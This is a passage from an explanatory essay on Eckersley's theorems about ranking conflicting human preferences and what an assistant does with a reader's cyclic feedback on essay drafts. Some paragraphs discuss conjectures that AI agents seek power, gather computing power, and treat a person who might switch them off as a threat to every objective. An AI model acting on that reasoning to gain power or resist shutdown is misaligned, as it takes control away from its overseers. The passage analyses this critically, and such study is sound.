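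Eckersley thinks learning from human judgements doesn't avoid this problem, because people who accept all the principles will give cyclic answers. A system must therefore break some of the principles or leave some comparisons uncertain. Since neither philosophers nor the public agree on which principle to give up, Eckersley recommends uncertainty and calculates how much is needed.

If the system uses a partial ordering, it must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open. If it left only one open, the others would settle it by transitivity. For the reader's cycle, it could keep at most one of her three preferences. (Bernheim and Rangel's procedure could keep two because its results need not be transitive.)

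If the system instead assigns probabilities to different rankings, at least one preference in a cycle of m comparisons must have a probability of 1/m or more of being reversed. As with the triangle inequality, this is because every ranking reverses at least one preference in the cycle. The reader's chances of reversal are 35%, 20% and 45%, and spreading them evenly would reduce the largest to a third, the lowest it can be.

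These results follow from the definitions, but it is less certain that they lead to a safe design. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. He also conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture follows from the theorems, which show only that a complete ranking must break some principle, not that it will break one badly or that an agent with such a ranking will seek power.

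Uncertainty may not prevent power-seeking either. Suppose a system is unsure whether its user cares most about accuracy, kindness or brevity. More computing power would help with all three, so the system may be certain that it should acquire more. Similarly, a person who might switch the system off threatens every objective it could have, so this case seems to fall under the exception in the second conjecture.

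A system could also turn its uncertainty back into a single objective by averaging the reader's scores, weighted by how often she uses each criterion. A then comes narrowly first, as we saw earlier, and the system acts on this complete ranking as confidently as if it had never been uncertain. Safety therefore depends on how the system acts when it is uncertain. Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best only if that action leads the next by a certain margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

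The theorems better support the more modest conclusion that if a person's principles conflict, a system misrepresents her values when it reports them as a single certain ranking.

### What an assistant would do when the criteria disagree

Under all four views, an assistant should not give the reader D. The views differ on what it should do about A, B and C.

| View of her cycle | What the assistant would do | Main drawback |
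|---|---|---|
| It is a mistake | Ask her, by pointing out the cycle and letting her revise it | She may make up a ranking just to be consistent |
| It is reasonable | Randomise, for example with a maximal lottery | She usually prefers some other draft to the one she gets |
| Her preferences are incomplete | Defer to her, by showing her the drafts and how they differ | She has to do the work herself |
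| A utility can be constructed | Compromise, by giving her A if the weights are equal | The weights may not be hers |

These pairings are looser than the table suggests. Someone who considers the cycle reasonable could also let her choose, and Armstrong's approach would include asking about her meta-preferences. Levi's view allows an assistant to choose for her when it has to, as long as it doesn't treat the choice as evidence of what she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have a general-purpose assistant follow the standards of a good assistant instead of just satisfying her preferences, and a good human editor would probably ask what the feedback is for.

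Eckersley's rule combines several of these responses. A is best 45% of the time and B 35%, judged by whichever criterion the reader is using at the time. If A must lead B by at least 5 percentage points, the assistant would give her A, but if the required margin is 20 points, it would ask her. The designer could set a low margin for feedback on a practice essay and a higher one for an application that she can submit only once.

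If the assistant asks and she says that kindness matters most, it still has to decide how widely to apply her answer. If she had a ranking all along, it can use her answer to judge later drafts. If her preferences were incomplete, she may have decided only about this essay, and she could choose accuracy next time without having changed her mind.
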